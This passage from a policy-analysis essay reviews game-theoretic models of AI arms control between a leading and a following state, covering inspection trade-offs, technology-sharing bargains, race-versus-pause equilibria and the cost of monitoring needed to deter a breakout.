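The example subtracted a fixed 5 points for inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead makes this loss depend on what the inspectors see, and the loss can prevent a deal. In the paper, one state may arm in secret, and another decides whether to accept a deal, arm in response or go to war. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state is better off complying. They must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state prefers the deal to using the information to attack or race ahead. No deal is possible if even the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating reveal too much.

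Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, some level of inspection would always support a deal, even if the inspected state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Good enough inspection would warn the slower state in time for it to respond as it would have without an agreement. A short response window therefore means that inspectors have to see more, which increases the danger to the inspected state, but it does not by itself rule out an authority.

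Iraq is the clearest of these cases. In the 1990s, inspectors could not be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes without access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections although it had no such weapons left, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it did.

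A state may want to hide its military weakness as much as its strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. The great powers could still limit large warships, because spies could count them without permission. They never managed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production. AI looks much more like aircraft than like warships. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets.

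It is hard to say whether the leader or the follower would have more to lose from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be riskier for closed societies and for states that keep other secrets at the same sites, which suggests that China would be more exposed. Weisiger argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring nuclear weapons is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. A follower with few large data centres could likewise reveal much of its capacity in a handful of visits. Inspectors who counted its chips might also learn how many it had imported despite export controls, and through whom.

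The leader has better research to steal, and a stolen training method could directly shorten its lead. The leader may also need closer inspection because it would have the least left to do in a breakout. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as the IAEA's, and that a cyber weapon loses much of its value once others know about it. Counting chips would therefore probably expose the follower more, while checking what laboratories do with them would probably expose the leader more. Joint enforcement against both states would require some of each kind of inspection.

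Better inspection methods could reduce the problem. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had by then given up on "anytime anywhere" inspections, which they decided they could not accept at home either. They devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An AI authority would need something similar, perhaps a way to confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying, but each side would have to trust it not to share its other findings with the rival.

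### Trading technology for restraint

In principle, a side payment can make an unequal authority acceptable, but either side may later break a cash deal. Suppose the leader pays the follower each year to stay out of the race. The leader keeps advancing, so the follower becomes less of a threat, and at some point the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and re-enters the race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and stops paying earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither has a reason to start the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

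In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leading state share technology in exchange for the follower stopping its research. In their model, either state's research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, they return to racing. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and it remains close enough to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

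Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between leader and follower and on how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If they are worth more, the follower keeps racing however far behind it is, and the bargain may hold only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case with high stakes, a follower that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides cooperate. When it is three or more, the leader refuses to share because it feels safe enough without the deal.

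Lowering the stakes does not help in this case. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 units per period to 1, the follower cooperates at any gap, but the leader never does, because it was sharing only out of fear of losing. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two sides do not cooperate at any gap, because each gains too much from doing its own research or keeping its results. This could well be the case today, since AI already has large commercial and military uses long before anyone has reached the final prize.

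With some combinations of numbers, the model supports a cash deal but not a technology-sharing deal. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is probably far off, because without it the follower would soon fall too far behind to be worth paying. The bargain can also survive poor monitoring. Both sides still comply in some cases in a version where the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, and in some cases in another where the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered.

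Stafford and Trager see the same exchange in the nuclear non-proliferation regime, where most states gave up weapons and received help with civilian nuclear energy. For AI, the leader's contribution could be as simple as relaxing export controls. But Chinese laboratories already gain much through diffusion, and the United States cannot offer them what they already get without an agreement. The model also measures the gap between states in discoveries, which nobody knows how to convert into months.

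The bargain does not limit the leader, which continues its research until it reaches transformative AI. The bargain could support an authority that pays followers to hold back, but an authority able to stop the leader would need a different one.

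## Game models of a single choice between racing and pausing

Some models are simpler than bargaining theory, which assumes that states can offer each other terms. In these models there are no payments or promises, and each state chooses once how much danger to accept for the sake of speed. An authority has little left to enforce if both states would hold back anyway. If one state would race whatever the other did, an authority would have to restrain or compensate it.

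### Closeness, hostility and knowledge of one's rank

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that many later models build on. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner picked a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

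If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, a follower that is Δ behind must lower its own level to s − Δ. That level is its chance of avoiding disaster, and so its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and a leader that took more care would give the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest enmity (e = 1), the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would reduce this to 40 percent.

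Extra competitors make the race more dangerous, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams picked at random. If capabilities vary between 0 and 2 and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. This is a reason for an authority that keeps third states out of the race, even if it cannot slow the first two.

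Those figures assume that every team's capability is public. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 42 to 33 percent, and if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, it falls to zero. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability. But with capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability (56 percent) than when capabilities are public (42 percent).

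In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a score 0.2 higher has a 73 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 10. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds more.

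Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish sooner. Decisiveness could change in the same way in AI if developers become more confident about which methods lead to the most powerful systems.

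Public knowledge of capabilities has two effects in this model. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow one cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the second effect is larger only when m is above about 6. They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly because it thought it was behind. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union demonstrated its capability publicly. President Eisenhower began treating the American satellite programme as urgent only after that launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

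The paper has only one example for each combination of gap and secrecy, so these cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. They still suggest a difficulty for an authority that measures capabilities. If its inspectors confirmed a wide lead, the follower might calm down. But if they confirmed a lead of two months in a decisive race, both governments might cut more corners than they do now, when they can still dispute the size of the lead. The measurements would also have to cover unreleased models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, rivals can see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay.

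The effect of a narrow gap also depends on how hostile the follower is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind will use one even without catching up. In that case the shared danger falls if it does catch up, so a small gap can be more dangerous than no gap.

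### When a state would rather pause

A government deciding whether to accept a moratorium faces a choice between two options, not a continuous range of safety levels. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models each state as either racing towards superintelligence or pausing, and defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

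A state that wins safely gets 1 point. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing when W = 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses C points, and C can be much larger than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a catastrophe is never worse than a complete defeat. Dropping that assumption is the main reason outright pausing is more attractive in this model.

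The odds of winning depend on the capability gap Δ and on σ, the uncertainty about how far capability decides the race. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this formula, with σ as the inverse of decisiveness. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the same scale as Δ, so a follower that is 0.2 behind would still be 0.05 behind if it raced alone.

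Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

The first condition compares what a state gains by racing with what it risks. Some of its wins are ones it would have had anyway, and a share (1 − e^(−B))q are taken from its rival. Each of those taken from the rival is worth W. But when the state races, every win carries a 15 percent chance of losing the point and suffering C, an expected loss of 0.15 × (1 + C). Pausing is better when this loss is larger than W times the share taken from the rival.

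These conditions divide the possible cases into four regions. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

The table applies the paper's formulas to an example with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, which is not worked out in the paper. The last row assumes C = 2.5, meaning that a catastrophe is two and a half times as bad as a safe win is good.

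| | Parity, W = 1 | Lead of 0.2, W = 1 | Lead of 0.2, W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | C ≥ 1.59 | always | always |
| Leader pauses if the follower races | C ≥ 8.86 | C ≥ 1.35 | C ≥ 0.18 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 3.56 | C ≥ 1.28 |
| Follower pauses if the leader races | C ≥ 8.86 | C ≥ 16.38 | C ≥ 7.69 |
| Outcome when C = 2.5 | both pause or both race | leader pauses, follower races | both pause |

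When neither state leads, a joint pause can hold, but a joint race is also stable. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it would probably win anyway and does not need to take the extra risk. The follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. About two-thirds of its wins from racing are wins it would not have had by pausing. It accepts the added risk to get them, so it races and the joint pause fails.

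If the winner's advantage, W, is cut from 1 to 0.5, the loser keeps half the value of winning. The follower then does better by pausing, and the joint pause is again the only stable outcome. An institution that shared the gains could lower W in this way, as could any development that made coming second less frightening. Doubling σ to 0.2 while leaving W at 1 also restores the joint pause, because cutting corners then improves the follower's odds less, and the follower's threshold falls to 1.57.

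### How much the result depends on the set-up

A state that pauses in these formulas can still win. At a lead of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of building superintelligence safely and keeping the whole prize if both states pause, and a 62 percent chance if only the leader pauses. The agreement is therefore closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, which helps explain why the leader favors it.

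A real freeze, in which neither state builds superintelligence, would instead make the leader harder to persuade than the follower. With the example's odds and W = 1, a state that broke the freeze alone could expect 0.46 points if it were the leader and 0.18 if it were the follower. The leader would therefore stay in the freeze only if it valued a world without superintelligence nearly half as much as a safe victory, while the follower would stay in for much less. Roussel and colleagues' result concerns whether states would develop the technology safely, so it is of little help in predicting whether a leader would let an authority stop it.

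The model also assumes that racing has no downside except the danger. At a lead of 0.4, a follower would race to raise its chance of winning from about 2 percent to 8 percent unless C was at least 4.09. A real government would also consider the expense and might well decide not to race. The model includes no monitoring or punishment, so the leader cannot make its own pause conditional on seeing the follower pause. The Subversion region therefore probably exaggerates how often a follower would exploit a cautious leader.

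Roussel and colleagues present σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ only makes the winner harder to predict. A government that seriously doubted superintelligence would ever arrive might have other reasons to pause, or to ignore the subject.

The paper assumes a 15 percent risk based on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those answers were about advanced AI in general, so they do not support the model's assumption that racing carries all of the risk and pausing carries none. If racing added only 5 percentage points of risk, the threshold for a joint pause at parity would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, and two equal states with C at 2.5 would race. If it added 30 points, the follower's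 threshold at a lead of 0.2 would fall to 1.79, and a joint pause could hold without any change in the winner's advantage.

The paper does not estimate C. It argues that governments increasingly see it as high, citing open letters by scientists, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the founding of AI safety institutes. The opinion polls it cites are American, but in the example the follower, China, is the state that has to be persuaded, so the Chinese government's estimate of C matters most. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state that cares a great deal about disasters takes less care when its rival cares less about them.

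### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Two theoretical papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether states would keep a pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to hold back as long as its rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

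Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race very dangerous. If superintelligence would give that advantage, the rival has reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would be as dangerous as losing to the rival. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose of an American project meant to protect democracy.

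In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The paper concludes that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 points, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth much more than racing alone (10 points against 2), an assumption the paper supports with arguments, not measurements.

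The two states in the example are identical, so it does not show what a lead would do. The rest of the paper suggests that a lead of any size is dangerous, though the danger depends on the size. A follower that expects to lose might attack. It might refrain if it thought it could win, but the race would then be too close for either side to have time for safety. A lead may also affect whether the leader thinks it should wait. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If a long lead lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10 percent, it would wait.

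The argument is strongest against people who believe in a decisive advantage. If the advantage is large but not decisive, as Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence would suggest, states could still want to get there first, and the danger of pre-emptive war would be smaller. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That claim is harder to defend now that companies sell their most capable systems to the public.

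Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a more conditional answer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that finishes first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal programme while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, where x is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

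(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 16 points, so a country that expects the shared cost to be 10 accelerates whatever its rival does. If the cost is 20, the game becomes a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma. Despite the titles of their papers, Abraham and Katzke agree that enough danger makes restraint stable, and disagree about how much danger there is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* fits the same pattern, since its condition for a joint pause between two equal states is the RAND condition with the expected cost of an unsafe victory in place of c.

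Cooperation is harder in other models because they leave out the dangers of advanced AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures each country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that assumption, a country that slows down for safety can only lose, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a game in which the United States and China each choose once. They end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible under some conditions only once the model includes growing risks such as misuse and loss of control.

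Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which both countries earn something from ordinary AI until artificial general intelligence arrives. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 6 points. When the technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will keep to the normal programme if that earns it at least about 0.7 points more per round than accelerating alone. Cooperation is therefore easier when the technology is likely to be further off, but only if careful development earns more in the meantime. It may well earn less, because commercial AI companies are competing to release products first.

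### Whether a lead helps depends on where the danger comes from

The RAND model has no leader, so it cannot show the effect of one. The table therefore combines its condition with the winning odds from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, again with σ = 0.1 and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. It gives the cost that would keep a follower from racing against a leader that holds back. In the middle column, racing is dangerous only if the racing state wins. In the last column, racing imposes a cost whoever wins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume.

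| Lead | Cost needed if only a reckless win is dangerous | Cost needed if racing itself is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.075 | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 4.09 | 0.06 |

The two columns use different measures of cost, so only the direction of change is comparable. In the middle column, a larger lead always makes the follower harder to restrain, because a follower that rarely wins rarely causes the catastrophe and has little to lose by trying. In the last column, the follower is hardest to restrain when it is slightly behind. Once the lead exceeds 0.15, the amount the follower gains by cutting corners, the follower is easier to restrain than an equal, because it would endanger everyone for a small improvement in its chances. This resembles the finding by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that a hostile follower is most dangerous when it is fairly close.

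Neither assumption is fully realistic. A follower that builds a dangerous system a few months after the leader could still cause a disaster by losing control of it, unless the leader's AI could by then prevent the harm. Roussel and colleagues say their model omits this risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it in one version of their model, where the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If failed or second-place projects cause much of the danger, a wide lead is better for a joint pause than the worked example suggests.

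The source of the danger also matters once a race has begun. In the RAND model, a country whose rival accelerates suffers the loss c whatever it does, so even an enormous c gives it no reason to hold back. The same point is central to the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), in which rivals decide when to deploy. A larger shared catastrophe does not deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. This argument challenges the hope that growing fear of AI will stop a race already under way.

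One state's caution may still reduce the danger. In the worked example, a leader that pauses while the follower races still has a 62 percent chance of winning, and its win would be safe, so it pauses even if C is as low as 1.35. A follower that pauses while the leader races has almost no chance of winning, so its pause would barely reduce the danger, and it pauses only if C is more than 16. The leader therefore has more reason than the follower to pause first, provided that it does not lose its lead by pausing.

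At parity, or in any coordination game, the result depends on what each government expects of the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If so, an American sprint to prevent a Chinese victory could cause China to race. But avoiding a race also requires both governments to see the danger. In the RAND example, suppose the leader puts the shared cost at 20 and the follower puts it at 10. The follower accelerates because it expects to gain 16, and the leader, which would have preferred a joint pause, accelerates in response.

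## Models in which the lead changes over time

The single-choice models treat the lead as fixed. But during an agreement that lasts for years, a follower can catch up, inspectors can discover a secret programme, and the other state can restart its own programme in response. Gan models how long a follower would need to overtake a leader that has stopped, and how much monitoring would deter the follower from trying.

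### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Let G be the capability gap, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ (delta) the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

The follower in the earlier example is 60 points behind and gains 2 points a month from its own research and 8 from diffusion, so δ is 8/60, or 0.133, and δG/a is 4. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which makes T about 12 months. This is twice the six-month calendar lag because diffusion adds less as the gap closes.

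The extra warning time therefore depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan calculates that, for a catch-up time of twelve months, diffusion would have to account for 58 percent of that progress with a lag of eight months and 94 percent with a lag of four.

Where diffusion is strong, widening the gap increases warning time less than proportionally. If the gap in the example doubles to 120 points and a and δ stay the same, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to about 16.5. Slowing the follower also has a moderate effect. In Gan's full model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9.

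Warning time also shrinks during a pause if both states keep installing chips, even though the capability gap stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower broke out one year into a pause, a would be 4 instead of 2, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months. The full model, in which the follower's research also accelerates as it catches up, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A cap on chips would keep warning time from shrinking, but the follower has reason to resist a cap because it would also preserve the leader's larger stock.

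For roughly the first year, the leader could pause without any agreement. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research lowers that chance to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. An agreement adds much more if it lasts longer, since a two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7 percent and a three-year one to 2.3 percent.

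However, these figures hold only if the first state to complete the transition to superhuman AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the leader's solo pause and 79 percent even with the two-year joint pause. A leader's interest in an authority therefore depends a good deal on whether it thinks winning would make the follower's AI harmless.

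### What it costs to deter a breakout

In the second part of the model, the states play a game at a single review date during a planned 36-month pause. Each state can comply or secretly advance. Gan assigns 1 point to survival and a further 4 to strategic control, which the states expect to share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 points from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

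| What a state does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while the other waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses while the other pauses | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races while the other races | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These inputs are all illustrative, as are the dates calculated from them. The dates show whether an agreement would last longer or end sooner if conditions changed, but they cannot be used to predict how long a real one would last.

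Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. Their chance of discovering it within a response window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other state restarts and the cheating state gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Compliance gives a payoff of 2.5, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 32 percent. With a 12-month window, this requires an average rate of one finding every 31 months. With a six-month window, it requires twice that rate.

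The states also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 points from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost to each state at 27 × m, so neither will pay for an m above 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery, a period Gan calls the critical window. Once the follower could catch up in less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost each state more than it gains from the pause. In the baseline case, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

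| Cost of monitoring | Critical window | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Twice the baseline | 13.79 months | never |

If the cost is halved, cooperation is supportable for as long as a breakout could succeed. That period ends at month 31.8, after which the pause would end before the follower could catch up. If the cost is doubled, the agreement cannot begin. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9, which is a reason to worry about an authority whose council must debate every response. The date moves later, to month 25.5, if the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, because this makes the pause itself more valuable.

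"Supportable" is a fairly weak standard, since at a 32 percent chance of discovery, 68 percent of breakouts would succeed. The follower complies only because a breakout would leave it worse off on average. Even if both states paid for as much monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time, and a defence ministry might well refuse to accept that risk. Joint racing also remains a stable outcome in the game, so two states could fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both.

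Discovery deters cheating only if the other state would resume racing. In the baseline it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But if a race is dangerous enough, the state that discovers the cheating does better to keep waiting. Gan also replaces the risks chosen for the baseline with those from the scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. No amount of monitoring can then deter a breakout until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to resume racing to be credible. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

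A much smaller danger does not help either. If unpaced development by a single state carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat to punish violations by racing is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. When the risk is high, states have more reason to pause, but the threat to race can be hard to believe. A penalty that did not involve racing, such as Plan A's destruction of computing power, might avoid this problem.

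### When the rivals are more alike

Gan next keeps the follower six months behind but lets it do more of its own research and rely less on diffusion, as it would with more computing power.

| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
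| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months | never |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.4 months | never |

The baseline follower is very weak, with its own research only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, which would give China a speed of 0.53, between the third and fourth rows. At the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement with a follower that fast would last less than 2.5 months, if it could begin at all.

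A longer lag can compensate for more equal computing power. Without diffusion, the agreement can begin only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind when it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months when it has half as much, and 4.9 months when it has a quarter as much. Gan's formula gives a threshold of a little over five months for the 3.5-to-1 ratio in computing power that Parrack estimates between leading laboratories. Current estimates of China's lag range from about two to nine months, on both sides of this threshold. Diffusion would raise the threshold. Cheaper monitoring would lower it, and at half the baseline cost an agreement could begin even if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was six months behind.

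If the two states are also equal in capability, the result depends on how large a lead a breakout must open to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation is never supportable. If 12 months is needed, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If 18 months is needed, it is supportable until month 22.8, which is longer than in the baseline with a clear leader.

The same question affects how much a leader should fear the follower. In Gan's baseline, it is decisive if the follower passes the leader's halted programme. But suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A leader that cared only about finishing first would have little reason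 to worry about this follower or the shrinking window.

So far the lead has been treated only as time, but it also affects what each state expects from a race, which makes the agreement harder to support. The baseline assumes that each side expects half of strategic control, which is odd for a leader with so much more computing power. If the leader expects 55 percent, the last date at which the agreement can be supported moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it moves to month 2.9.

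With 40 percent of control, the follower gains 1.38 points from a joint pause instead of 1.5, while a successful breakout would improve on a race by 2.44 points instead of 2.2. Inspectors now need a 43 percent chance of discovering a breakout to deter it, and the follower is willing to fund less monitoring. Together, these changes raise the critical window to 11.15 months. A side payment would reverse part of this increase. If the leader gave 0.12 points at the end to a follower that had complied, both would gain 1.5 points from the pause and the critical window would fall to about 8.8 months.

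By the same formulas, cooperation cannot begin at the baseline cost if the leader expects more than about 62 percent of control. Above two-thirds, a follower that caught the leader cheating would do better to keep waiting than to restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the leader. This is a serious problem for joint enforcement, which must also work against the strongest member. A lead gives the leader time to protect itself from the follower, but it does not help the follower respond to a breakout by the leader. Gan simply assumes that the follower starts with 12 months to respond.

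A lead can help an agreement by providing warning time, but it also hurts the agreement by giving the leader more bargaining power. Gan varies these two effects separately and does not estimate how a wider gap would change the leader's share of control. Under the simple catch-up formula, the gap would have to more than double to offset a rise in that share from 50 to 60 percent. If control goes mostly to whoever is slightly ahead, widening the lead would probably hurt an agreement more than it helps. The extra time could matter more if control depends mainly on other things, such as nuclear weapons or the size of the economy.

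### When the follower catches up before both slow down

In Gan's agreement, the follower has to stay behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines what happens when it does not. The paper models two profit-seeking firms with no treaty or inspectors, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

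Each firm can change how fast its capability grows at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge grows at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Danger arises only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it stays the same or rises as that gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

In the paper's "pacing" equilibrium, a firm that is behind races at full speed, and the leader chooses when to stop racing and wait. If the follower catches up at the point safety knowledge has reached, both firms then advance at speed g. The follower has no reason to wait before then, because only the leading system creates danger and catching up adds none. Joint pacing therefore starts from a tie, and a leader that waits loses its whole lead.

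The leader may be willing to wait for the follower to catch up if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one worked example, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly in line with safety knowledge, and the follower has 0.10. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing immediately earns 0.3448. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to make the leader race. When safety knowledge is far behind capability, the leader never waits, because the pause would have to last too long. A state that wanted its rival to wait would need to convince it before safety knowledge had fallen too far behind.

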